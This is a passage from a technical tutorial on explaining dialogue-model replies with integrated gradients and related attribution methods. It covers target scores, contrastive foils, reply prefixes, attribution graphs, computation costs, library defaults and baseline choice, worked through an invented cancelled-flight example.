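If a Captum user supplies no reply, the library generates one by greedy decoding and stops after 25 tokens. Most deployed assistants sample their replies and write much longer ones, so Captum may explain a text that nobody has seen. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another attribution library, recommends generating the text first and passing it in as the target. Passing the stored token IDs is safer than passing a string, because the tokenizer may split the string into different tokens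 from the ones the model generated. It may also add a start marker, which Captum would score as part of the reply unless the user lists it among the tokens to skip.

### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

The translation example used probabilities as target scores, the table above uses log-probabilities, and some software uses logits. The differences come from the softmax function. If a reply token has logit $u$ and probability $p$, then

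$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial u}=p(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial u}=1-p$$

These factors multiply whatever effect an input token has on the logit:

| Probability of the token | Factor for the logit | Factor for the probability | Factor for the log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

When the model gives a token a probability of $p=0.99$, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability are both nearly zero. This is called saturation, and it affects the tokens the model is most certain about. Gradient × input would then give only tiny scores, even if one word in the dialogue history had determined the prediction. IG is less affected because it also collects gradients at points on the path where the model is less certain.

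For an unlikely token with $p=0.01$, the gradient of the probability is again close to zero, while the gradient of the log-probability is close to its maximum. This matters in dialogue because a prompt can have many good replies, so the first word of the chosen one may have a low probability.

Within one column of gradient × input, switching between probability and log-probability changes only the scale. The gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so every input token's score is scaled by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. For IG the ranking can change, because $p$ varies along the path and using probability as the target gives less weight to points where the output token is unlikely.

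Under every method, comparisons between columns depend on whether probabilities or log-probabilities are used. In the running example, the message raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.007 to 0.37, that of "about" from 0.07 to 0.14, and that of "that" from 0.41 to 0.61. With probabilities, the column totals are therefore 0.36, 0.06 and 0.20. The total for "that" is over three times the total for "about", whereas with log-probabilities it was smaller. Neither order is wrong, because log-probability totals measure the ratio between the two probabilities of a token, while probability totals measure the difference. For a whole reply, though, log-probabilities have an advantage, because they add up to the log-probability of the reply, while the sum of the token probabilities has no such meaning.

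The logit avoids the vanishing factor, but it gives credit to history words that merely raise all the logits equally. One can see how the log-probability avoids this by writing out its full gradient. For reply token $k$, with all gradients taken with respect to the input embeddings,

$$\nabla\log p_k=(1-p_k)\Big(\nabla u_k-\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{p_j}{1-p_k}\,\nabla u_j\Big)$$

The sum is a weighted average over all the other tokens in the vocabulary, in which likelier tokens have more weight. The gradient of the log-probability therefore compares the chosen token with its competitors, and then shrinks the comparison by the factor $1-p_k$. (It is also possible to score a change in the whole predicted distribution instead of one token, as some deletion tests do.)

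### Why this token and not that one

The competitors in that average are a mixed group. Some would be ungrammatical, some would be rude, and some would mean the same thing as the chosen token. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, propose naming a single competitor, which they call the foil. The target score is then the score of the chosen token minus that of the foil, and contrastive gradient × input is

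$$A^{\mathrm{con}}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\,(u_{\text{token}}-u_{\text{foil}})}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

Their example is the unfinished sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the most credit to the last word, "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but not why the verb is "barking". "Dog" makes "barking" more likely than the foil "crying", and "stop" makes it more likely than the foil "walking".

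The contrastive score also removes the softmax factor. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because the normalising sum cancels. The derivative of this difference with respect to the chosen token's logit is 1, however certain the model is. Anything that raises both logits equally also cancels.

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive scores identify the right evidence. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a single word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". For 12 kinds of pair, they wrote rules that identify the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "teenagers", and checked how highly each method ranked it in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). The contrastive versions did better overall than the ordinary ones,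 which didn't always beat random scores. In most cases, the contrastive versions' advantage grew with the distance between the relevant word and the prediction.

The comparison suits the contrastive method because the rules mark the word that decides between two alternatives. Only the contrastive score compares those two, while the ordinary score compares "themselves" with the entire vocabulary. The result therefore supports asking a narrower question more than it supports a particular way of using gradients. The comparison also assumes that the models rely on the word a grammarian would name.

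The analyst has to choose a foil for a dialogue reply, and the attributions depend on that choice. If the foil for "Sorry" is "Great", "cancelled" would probably get most of the credit. If the foil is "Apologies", the user's message might get very little credit, and an instruction about tone in the system prompt might get more. Contrasting whole replies is harder because "Sorry about that" and "Great to hear" have different prefixes after the first word, so the analyst must decide which tokens to compare. Inseq, the library by Sarti and colleagues, accepts a user-supplied alignment for this purpose. But no alignment between two unrelated replies is obviously correct, so contrastive scores are most useful at the first token where the replies diverge.

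### What to do with the reply prefix

In the running example, the baseline replaced the user's message but kept the reply prefix. When the model predicts "about", the word "Sorry" is therefore the same in the input and the baseline. IG multiplies by the difference between the two, so "Sorry" gets an attribution of exactly zero. Sundararajan and colleagues' start and end markers got zero for the same reason. The attributions only measure how much the message added once "Sorry" was in place, which was 0.6, so "Sorry" may still have influenced "about".

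One can also replace the prefix. Suppose the log-probability of "about" is −2.6 with only the message blank and −7.0 with "Sorry" blank as well. The total to explain is then 5.0, which IG divides among five words. In this invented case, "Sorry" gets 4.0, "cancelled" 0.5, "flight" 0.3, "My" 0.2 and "was" 0.0. The user's message now gets 1.0 in total instead of 0.6, although the model and the text are the same, because the path has changed and IG computes the gradients for the message words at points where "Sorry" is partly blank.

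Replacing the prefix also leaves the sum over the whole reply without a simple meaning. Each column still adds up to its own difference, but the baseline scores no longer add up to the log-probability of the reply under a blank history, because that would require the real prefix at every step. The total will usually be larger than if the real prefix were kept, because the words of a fluent sentence predict each other well.

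The prefix can contain the most interesting part of the explanation. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with the masculine pronoun "zijn" instead of the correct "haar". For "zijn", the English word "teacher" scored only 0.03, while "leraar", the masculine noun that the model had just written, scored 0.13. When they replaced "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht", the noun's score for the correct pronoun rose by 0.18. They suggest that a bias towards masculine forms in the model's output may have caused the error, a hypothesis that would have been hard to find from the scores for the English words alone.

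However, high scores for the prefix can also obscure the influence of the history. Poché and colleagues show a small language model's scores for the continuation "but, for HF language models, it is even better". The most influential word for "models" is "language", the word immediately before it. This is probably accurate, but it doesn't show how the text the model was responding to affected its choice. Poché and colleagues used blanking instead of gradients, but Yin and Neubig found that gradient × input also favours the preceding word.

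Explaining why the next word appeared where it did requires scores for the prefix. To measure what the user's message contributed to a given reply, it's better to hold the prefix fixed, which keeps the totals interpretable. Computing scores for the prefix and then deleting them is riskier. If the prefix had its own baseline, the remaining scores would no longer add up to an interpretable total, and most of the credit for "about" would be lost without any indication.

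### Influence through earlier reply tokens

"Cancelled" may have had little direct effect on "about", but it was the main reason for "Sorry", and "Sorry" was the main reason for "about". The columns of an attribution table don't show this indirect influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, December 2025) proposed chaining the columns together.

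Their method, CAGE, starts from a table that includes the reply prefix. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the scores for each reply token by their total, so that they become shares $w_{t,i}$ that add up to 1. The overall influence $c_{t,i}$ of history token $i$ on reply token $t$ is its direct share plus whatever reaches $t$ through earlier reply tokens:

$$c_{t,i}=w_{t,i}+\sum_{s<t}w_{t,s}\,c_{s,i}$$

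Here $s$ runs over the reply tokens before $t$. In the running example, "cancelled" accounts for 2.6 of the 4.0 for "Sorry", a share of 0.65. For "about", with the prefix included, "Sorry" accounts for 4.0 of the 5.0, a share of 0.80, and "cancelled" has a direct share of 0.10. The overall influence of "cancelled" on "about" is therefore 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.24 for "flight", 0.12 for "My" and 0.02 for "was".

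These four numbers always add up to 1 because every chain ends in the history, so the history receives all the credit however little it mattered. If the model replied "I don't know" to every message, the graph would still distribute 100% of the influence among the user's words. The graph also discards the size of the effect, so a reply token whose log-probability changes by 0.4 because of the input counts as much as one whose log-probability changes by 4.0. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not as a direct reading of the model's internal computation.

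They also describe simple sums over the reply tokens as incomplete, because the sums omit influence that passes through earlier tokens. But the simple sum is complete for the log-probability of a whole reply: the 5.0 in the first table is exactly the difference that the message makes, and the effect of "cancelled" on "Sorry" has its own column. The objection is much stronger when one explains only the end of a long reply. If a model solves an arithmetic problem in several steps, its final answer may depend almost entirely on the previous line, so the column for the answer shows little of the influence of the user's question.

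Walker and Ewetz tested the method on tasks of this kind, using four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the initial table in five ways, including IG with 20 points on the path. The tasks were arithmetic word problems, questions that require combining several facts, and requests to list some of the facts in the prompt, but none was a dialogue task.

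In the arithmetic test, the words "Unrelated sentence." were inserted between the sentences of each problem. The coverage score was the fraction of genuine sentences whose share of the credit was within 50% of an equal share. Chaining improved this score in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For IG, coverage rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on one model and from 0.38 to 0.41 on another, and fell very slightly on the other two, for an average gain of about 4%. The large gains came from methods that replace whole sentences. The score treats every genuine sentence as equally important, so a faithful attribution could score badly on a problem where the answer depends mostly on one sentence.

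They also ran deletion tests, in which they replaced the highest-ranked sentences of the prompt first and tracked how quickly the probability of the original output fell. Chaining did better in all 120 comparisons, though these aren't independent, since they use the same tasks and two closely related measures. The improvements for IG range from substantial (0.474 to 0.412 in one case, where lower is better) to negligible (0.244 to 0.241 in another).

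The starting table also mattered. In 8 of 12 combinations of model and task, even IG with chaining did worse than sentence replacement without chaining on the simpler of the two measures. Sentence replacement has an advantage here because it uses the same operation as the test.

Walker and Ewetz conclude from a further experiment that removing the constraints on the shares consistently worsens the results. Their numbers support this for sentence replacement, but not for the gradient-based method they included, which multiplies IG by attention weights. On one model, that method scored 0.351 when the shares had to add up to 1 and 0.346 when they didn't. On a larger model, this requirement made no difference.

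Their experiments chain sentences, and they point out that this changes nothing when the output is a single sentence. A reply like "Sorry about that" would require chaining individual tokens, which they define but don't test. The method is more relevant to assistants that write out long reasoning before they answer.

### From coordinates to words

Each entry in the table combines hundreds or thousands of coordinate scores. Captum adds them up with their signs, as IG's author does, according to a comment in Captum's source code. Another common choice is a norm, which measures the scores' overall magnitude. Sarti and colleagues used the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, in their study of gender bias in translation.

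The choice between the signed sum and the L2 norm can change how words rank. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates. For the target "Sorry", let the scores of "cancelled" be 2.0 and 0.6, and those of "was" be 1.5 and −1.4. The signed sums are 2.6 and 0.1, as in the table, but the L2 norms are 2.09 and 2.05, so the two words look almost equally important. A word with scores of −2.0 and −0.6 would also have a norm of 2.09, although it makes "Sorry" less likely.

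A norm therefore loses the sign as well as completeness. The norm of the plain gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to changes of the embedding in any direction, but it doesn't give a word's share of the target score. This sensitivity is still useful to know, because the model may well respond strongly to a word whose coordinates cancel. In Yin and Neubig's grammar tests, the gradient norm ranked the relevant words less well than the other methods did. Yin and Neubig left it out of their study with human readers for this reason, and because a norm gives no direction.

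Token scores can also be added or averaged when combining tokens into words or sentences. Adding the scores of "Expl" and "anation" preserves completeness. Walker and Ewetz instead average the token scores within each pair of sentences, which lowers the score of a long sentence with only one decisive word. Averaging may be acceptable for ranking sentences, but the averages don't add up to the change in the target score.

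### What it costs

Each point on the path requires one gradient computation, which is a forward and a backward pass through the model. With 50 points and a 30-token reply, the full table requires 50 × 30 = 1,500 gradient computations, but explaining only the summed log-probability of the reply requires 50. Because IG is linear, explaining the sum gives the same result as adding up the table's columns, provided both use the same baseline and treat the prefix the same way.

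| Method | Full table, 30 reply tokens | Summed reply score only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 30 | 1 |
| GradientSHAP, 5 draws | 150 | 5 |
| IG, 50 points | 1,500 | 50 |
| IG, 1,000 points | 30,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is the upper end of what Sundararajan and colleagues needed for translation. Poché and colleagues estimate that a typical gradient-based explanation in their library takes 5 to 20 gradient computations. That may be too few for IG, and the completeness check can show whether it is. In their gender bias study, Sarti and colleagues used enough points to keep the completeness gap below 0.05.

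A longer dialogue history makes each gradient computation slower but doesn't change how many are needed. A longer reply increases the number, unless one explains only the sum. Attribution graphs take many computations because they require a column for every reply token up to the one of interest. With 20 points and 300 tokens of reasoning before the answer, that is already 6,000 gradient computations.

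One compromise is to explain only a few chosen tokens, which takes less computation. Inseq lets the user mark the start and end of a span, as Sarti and colleagues explain. In the running example, the column for "Sorry" alone covers 80% of the effect of the user's message and takes a third of the computation of the full table. The user can find such columns in advance by running the model once with the real history and once with the baseline, then comparing the log-probabilities of the reply tokens.

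### What the software does by default

Captum explains log-probabilities when it applies gradient-based methods to language models. It supports IG, GradientSHAP and a version of gradient × input, and it returns one set of scores for each reply token and another for the whole reply. According to its source code, Captum runs the chosen method separately for each reply token, then discards the scores of the earlier reply tokens. With IG, this loses nothing if those tokens have the same embeddings in the input and the baseline, because their scores are zero. With gradient × input, the discarded scores generally aren't zero, so the returned table omits information such as the influence of "Sorry" on "about".

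Interpreto has different defaults. Poché and colleagues chose logits as the target because softmax makes each class's score depend on all the others. Their library reports scores for words instead of tokens and multiplies gradients by the input. It shows one column at a time, after the user selects a reply token.

Inseq, a library by Sarti and colleagues, generates a reply, unless the user supplies one, and then explains it step by step. The user can choose which score to explain, such as a probability or a contrastive difference. When computing IG, Inseq's *gradient attribution* module multiplies the gradients by the input's difference from the baseline by default, as completeness requires.

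IG can give different tables for the same model and reply, because Interpreto explains logits by default and Captum explains log-probabilities.

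## Choosing the baseline

An attribution explains the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a second input, called the baseline. In the running example, the log-probability of "Sorry" is −1.0 after "My flight was cancelled" and −5.0 after a blank message. Suppose it is −1.2 after "My flight was delayed" and −6.0 after "My flight was confirmed". With the blank baseline, IG divides 4.0 among the four words. With "My flight was delayed" as the baseline, "cancelled" gets 0.2, and with "My flight was confirmed" it gets 5.0. The other three words get zero in both cases because they match the baseline. Each result is correct for its own comparison. The blank baseline helps explain why the model apologised at all, while the "delayed" baseline shows that an apology is only slightly more likely after a cancellation than after a delay.

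*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that attribution scores for generated text have no definite meaning until the analyst specifies the model score, what stays fixed, the target output, the generation process and which features can receive credit. The baseline partly determines two of these, because any token it leaves unchanged stays fixed and can't receive credit.

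Most work on text uses a baseline meant to represent missing information. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) points out that researchers agree on this aim but have no measure of "missingness", which leaves the choice ambiguous. It instead proposes a baseline for which the model's prediction is as uninformative as possible. This makes sense for a classifier, where it means that all labels are about equally likely, but it works less well for a dialogue model. Even with no message to respond to, a good model gives "Hello" a higher probability than a closing bracket at the start of a reply, so a uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens would be a sign of a very strange input rather than an empty one.

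### The zero vector

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the prediction itself. They add that the baseline should contain no signal, because otherwise the attributions may reflect features of the baseline instead of the input. For images they use a black image, and for text they set all embeddings to zero.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends choosing a baseline whose score is near zero. This suits target scores that lie between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, but not the log-probabilities or logits used to explain replies. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and a logit of zero has no particular meaning. With either one, the attributions can only be interpreted as dividing up the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

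"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues for the zero vector as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so in the limit a word of no importance would have an embedding of zero. The paper concedes that no text corresponds to this input. It reports no measurements of embedding sizes, and its text models were a convolutional network and a recurrent one, not transformers.

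De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object that a zero baseline assumes that the zero vector carries no information, which is a strong assumption about the geometry of the embeddings. This assumption can fail in GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Adding the same vector $c$ to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector would leave the sums unchanged. GPT-2 also uses the token embeddings to compute its logits, but there the change only adds the same amount to every logit, so the model would give the same probabilities for every text. However, a zero embedding would now produce a different input to the first layer, so IG with a zero baseline could give different attributions. The average embedding doesn't have this problem, because it also moves by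 $c$. Models that encode position inside the attention layers don't allow this particular change.

De Cao and colleagues instead learn a replacement vector together with a small network, which is trained to replace as many tokens as possible while keeping the output close to the original. This avoids the assumption about zeros, but requires extra training for every model and task.

Some evidence also suggests that a language model's gradients can become unstable when its input vectors are near zero. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes training an autoregressive language model, which predicts each token from those before it, with some of the input tokens hidden. Replacing the hidden tokens with zero vectors often made the gradients explode, sometimes to infinity, and replacing them with the average embedding solved the problem. This may be because many current models divide each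 vector by its overall size before processing it, which means dividing by a number close to zero when the vector is close to zero. These gradients were used to train the model's weights, so the finding is only indirect evidence about IG.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares a gradient-based attribution method with a version that integrates from a zero baseline, and concludes that IG "performs poorly for LLMs" because part of the path lies outside the data the model was trained on. But the integrated version takes the norm of each token's scores instead of their sum. The comparison also uses only the zero baseline, so it may be a good reason to distrust that baseline, but it provides little evidence about IG with other baselines.

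Using zeros can also lead to a programming error. If the software expects token IDs, it treats each zero as the token with ID 0, which in GPT-2 is an exclamation mark.

### Tokens that stand in for missing text

Padding tokens fill up short texts so that all inputs in a batch have equal length. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a sequence of them as an empty sentence, but the software normally makes the model ignore padded positions, so the model has little opportunity to learn what padding means. IG can't ignore these positions, because the path has to end at real words, so it gives the model vectors that the model hasn't learned to process.

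*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the padding embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie very close to some words and far from others. It prefers the mask token because models such as BERT learn to replace it with a suitable word, so its embedding should be about equally close to all words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) also prefers the mask token, but for nearly the opposite reason. It suggests that padding may be a poor baseline because training did change its embedding. Both papers may be partly right, because BERT uses the same vectors for its inputs and its predictions. The padding vector can change as the model learns not to predict padding, even though the model never learns what padding means as an input.

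BERT's mask token stands for a hidden word that the model has to predict, not for the absence of a word. BERT was also trained on texts in which most words were visible, so a text made up entirely of mask tokens differs from its training data.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the unknown token and the average embedding as options alongside zeros and the mask token. The unknown token stands for words outside the vocabulary, so a model may associate it with rare names and misspellings. Many current dialogue models have no unknown token because their tokenizers can encode any text as bytes. The average embedding belongs to no token, so it normally never occurs in training. It also usually weights every vocabulary entry equally, so it reflects thousands of rare word fragments more than the few hundred words that make up most conversations.

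In many decoder-only models, the end-of-text token separates unrelated documents in the training data, so the model learns that text before the token is usually irrelevant to what follows. This makes the token a reasonable stand-in for an entire missing history, although long runs of it are rare in training. It is a worse choice for blanking one message in the middle of a conversation, because it may also signal that the earlier messages no longer matter.

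Real alternative histories, such as "My flight was delayed", are the only baselines that a dialogue model was certainly trained to respond to. They contain a signal, which Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to avoid, but this helps if the question is about that particular alternative. The points between the two histories are still not real text.

### Measured outputs and removal tests

Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the model's output for baselines made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding:

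| Maximum length in tokens | 100 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for mask tokens | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| Output for padding | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.40 |

They conclude that mask tokens better satisfy the condition of a near-zero score, but they don't specify which model or score these figures come from. Their experiments used BERT and DistilBERT models trained to classify sentiment, and a BERT model for answering questions. Several values exceed 1, so the score can't be a probability and is probably a logit. If so, a value near zero isn't necessarily neutral. For example, a sentiment classifier with logits of 0.07 and 3 is confident, while one with logits of 1.12 and 1.12 is undecided. Their main experiments change both the path and the baseline, so the results don't show how much the mask token helped.

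Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared four baselines, using a straight path from each with 300 points. The baselines replaced the words with zeros, mask tokens, padding or the average embedding, and kept the special tokens at the start and end unchanged. They tested these on BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on setting and achieving goals. They used 4,735 short texts, mostly tweets and sentences from film reviews and personal stories.

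The attributions were tested by measuring how much the score changed when the highest-ranked words were removed, and again when only those words were kept. The choice of baseline made little difference. The mask baseline was consistently the worst, by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equally good.

They also measured the output at each baseline. A score of zero is meaningful here because agency can be positive or negative. The zero vector's output was closest to zero for most text lengths, while padding and the average embedding gave high outputs for long texts. They recommend the zero vector because of this result and because it also did well on the other tests.

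Their results suggest that a baseline's near-zero output is a poor guide to the quality of its attributions. For long texts, padding and the average embedding had outputs far from zero, but they did as well as the zero vector in the removal tests. The mask baseline had a steadier output and the smallest numerical error, but did worst in those tests. These results all come from one model that gives one score per text, so the baselines may well rank differently for a model that writes replies.

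### Models with a trained blank

Decoder-only models usually have no token for missing information, because they learn to predict the next token from text in which every earlier token is visible. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that zero embeddings and padding are unfamiliar inputs for such models, which never learned to treat them as missing information. If blanking a word lowers the log-probability of "Sorry", the unfamiliar blank may be partly responsible.

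One remedy is to hide tokens during training. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* does this to help a model learn from limited data, not to explain the model, but the training at least includes inputs in which the average embedding replaces a hidden word.

Diffusion language models learn a mask token that stands for missing text during normal training. They generate text by starting from mask tokens and replacing them with words over several steps. In training, they learn to restore texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and used its mask embedding as the baseline for IG.

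Only the two ends of the path are then states the model was trained on, although they claim this of the whole path. In training, each position contains either the mask embedding or the embedding of a real token, never a vector 30% of the way between them. Training the mask embedding still makes the score at the baseline more meaningful. Their four interpretability metrics don't test the token attributions, because all four concern the concepts that the model represents internally.

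*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, October 2026) uses a mask baseline with DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter model adapted from GPT-2. The baseline masks the entire prompt and keeps the tokens generated so far, which corresponds to blanking the dialogue history while holding the reply prefix fixed. The attributions add up to the change in the model's score for those generated tokens when the prompt replaces the masks.

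Aswal and Hudelot integrate between the activations inside a chosen layer, not between embeddings. A generated token has the same embedding with or without the prompt, but its activation differs because at that layer it contains information from the prompt. The generated token can therefore receive some of the credit, and the scores of the prompt tokens alone may not add up to the full effect. With 1,000 points on the path, the total for all tokens was always within 0.8% of the difference in score, though their main analyses used only 12 points.

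In one example, the model had to decide whether "channel" had the same meaning in two sentences. The two occurrences of "channel" and the words around them received most of the attribution, and the fixed wording of the question received almost none. Aswal and Hudelot say they picked this example by hand and that such attributions are hypotheses to confirm by intervening on the model.

### Tokens that can't receive credit

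IG gives zero to any token that is the same in the input and the baseline, including the tokens of an unchanged reply prefix, however much the model relies on it. If the baseline consists of end-of-text tokens, any end-of-text token in the dialogue history gets zero. A token whose embedding is close to the baseline will also tend to get a low score, so a padding baseline can give a real word a low score if the padding vector lies near that word's embedding.

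*Beyond Attention* (2026) uses this property deliberately in a model of gut bacteria. Each input token is the sum of a species vector and a vector for that species' abundance in the sample. The baseline changes only the abundance, so the species vector gets an attribution of exactly zero, even though it is present at every point on the path and affects all the gradients. A tenfold increase in one species may mean something different from the same increase in another, and this difference appears in the scores for abundance.

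The same problem arises inside a network. *LIG* (2026), which analyses single transformer layers, sometimes uses a token as its own baseline, so the token's influence on itself is zero by construction. *LIG* replaces this zero with the score from a zero baseline, rescaled to match the other scores. Since the other scores already account for the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline, the added score makes the total too large.

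A token that is kept the same in the baseline can't receive credit, so in a heat map it looks the same as a token that had no effect. The heat map should mark these fixed tokens separately, for example in grey. Finding out whether a fixed token matters requires changing it and running the model again.

### Baselines for a conversation

A dialogue history contains markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends. If the baseline replaces these too, the model may no longer recognise that it should write a reply. Suppose the log-probability of "Sorry" is −5.0 when only the user's words are blank and −9.0 when the markers are blank as well. The total to explain rises from 4.0 to 8.0:

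$$\underbrace{-1.0-(-9.0)}_{8.0}=\underbrace{-1.0-(-5.0)}_{\text{the user's words: }4.0}+\underbrace{-5.0-(-9.0)}_{\text{the format: }4.0}$$

Half of the total attribution now has nothing to do with the cancelled flight. IG changes the words and the format markers together, so it doesn't separate the two halves and may attribute some of the format's effect to the words.

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, avoids this with a "structure-preserving baseline". It leaves the template and special tokens unchanged, replaces the image with a black one, and replaces the user's text with padding, or with end-of-text tokens if the model has no padding token. It also keeps the attention mask fixed, so the model attends to the same positions throughout. This is a sensible default for dialogue. The system prompt should usually stay fixed too, unless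 the question is whether one of its instructions caused the reply.

With several turns, the analyst must also decide how much to blank. Suppose a user writes "I'm flying to Oslo today", the model replies "Have a good trip", and the user then writes "It was cancelled". The log-probabilities of "Sorry" as the next word, again invented, might be:

| What the baseline blanks | Score at the baseline | Score with the full history | Total to explain |
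|---|---|---|---|
| First user turn | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second user turn | −5.5 | −1.0 | 4.5 |
| Both user turns | −5.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |

The totals for the separate turns add up to 5.0 rather than 4.0 because the turns interact. The first turn makes an apology more likely when the input also includes the cancellation, and less likely when it doesn't. Blanking one turn measures what that turn adds to the rest of the conversation. Blanking both gives a single total that IG divides between the two turns, and the first turn's share need not be 0.5.

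The model's own earlier replies are a further complication. If its first reply had been "Enjoy your flight to Oslo", blanking the user's first message would remove very little information, because the reply repeats it. The message would then get a low score even if the model would have answered quite differently without any mention of a flight. To measure the effect of the information rather than of one message, the baseline has to blank every turn that contains it. (Some methods go further in the other direction and use baselines that change only one word at a time.)

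### A set of baselines for GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP averages over many baselines, so the analyst must choose a set of them. For dialogue, the obvious source is a log of real conversations. Each sampled history must have as many tokens as the one being explained, because the method subtracts embeddings position by position. The simplest approach is to keep the template fixed and sample only the user's words.

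Other messages of the same length are easy to find for a four-token message, but there may be none for a long conversation, so one has to match the turns one by one and cut the longer ones. Cutting "I love my new kitchen table" to four words leaves "I love my new", and the model may respond by asking what the user meant. Padding shorter messages brings back the problems of padding.

Some sampled messages have the same word in the same position as the real message, and in those draws that word gets zero attribution. If 40% of the sampled messages start with "My", the attribution of "My" is only 60% of its average over the other draws. GradientSHAP therefore gives less credit to words that are common in the collection. This is useful for identifying what sets this message apart from others, but misleading for judging whether the model used the word at all.

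Averaging reduces the influence of any one unusual baseline, but it can also hide real differences. Suppose half of the sampled messages are good news and half are complaints. "Cancelled" might score 5.0 against the good news, because it makes an apology much more likely, and −0.2 against the complaints, which make an apology even more likely. The average, 2.4, is far from both scores. If 90% of the messages were complaints, as they might be in a customer service log, the average would be 0.32. The scores for each kind of baseline are therefore worth keeping, and the source of the collection is worth reporting.

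The result also varies between runs. If a token's score has standard deviation $\sigma$ across independent draws, its average over $R$ draws has standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{R}$. With $\sigma = 3.0$ and Captum's default of five draws, the standard error is 1.3. If the true scores of "cancelled" and "flight" were 2.6 and 0.9, some runs would rank them in the wrong order. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 900 draws.

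*XU-RS* (2026) averages over real prompts to explain a measure of how uncertain a language model is about its answer to a question. For SmolLM3, it uses 256 prompts from the training data as baselines and 512 draws. For a Llama model, it averages the results from three collections, each with 1,024 prompts and 1,024 draws. Using several collections is a good precaution because extra draws from the same 256 prompts only make the average over those prompts more precise, and a different 256 might give a different answer. Comparing the scores from two or three collections shows how much the choice of prompts matters.

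Aghababaei and colleagues also tested GradientSHAP, which did worse than IG in the removal tests on all four of their datasets. It was faster, taking 0.05 seconds per text against IG's 0.45. But they ran GradientSHAP with Captum's default settings, while they gave IG 300 points on the path. They don't report which baselines GradientSHAP used, so its poor results may come as much from too few draws or an unsuitable set of baselines as from the method itself.

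## Gradients recorded along the path

IG averages gradients along a path because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero even when the input matters. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) examined which parts of the path produce the attributions in three image classifiers. The largest attributions came from the part where the score had levelled off, so averaging had not removed the problem it was meant to solve.

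### Saturation in trained networks

The belief that IG deals with saturation goes back to measurements by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. They scaled 30 photographs from black to full brightness and recorded an image classifier's score for its predicted label. For most photographs, the score had levelled off by 20% of full brightness. The logit levelled off too, so the softmax was not the only cause.

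They saw similar behaviour in a recurrent language model that predicted the next word of a text. For 20 passages, they multiplied the embeddings of the first ten words by a factor that rose from 0 to 1. In all but one, the probability of the next word started near zero, varied in the middle of the range and was flat by the time the embeddings reached full size. The softmax that produced this probability may account for some of the flattening.

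In one example, the model predicts "than" after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient at the real input gave "more" a score of −0.0009, while IG gave it 0.66. The IG score makes sense to a reader because "than" often follows "more", but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Flat scores with large gradients

Miglani and colleagues split each path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its total change. Completeness also holds for each part separately, so the attributions from the steep part add up to 90% of the difference in score and those from the flat part to 10%. One might expect the flat part to hardly matter. These are their averages over 2,500 images, with a baseline of zeros:

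| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the path where the flat part starts | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Norm of the flat part's attributions divided by the steep part's | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Cosine similarity of steep part and flat part | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity of steep part and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity of flat part and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

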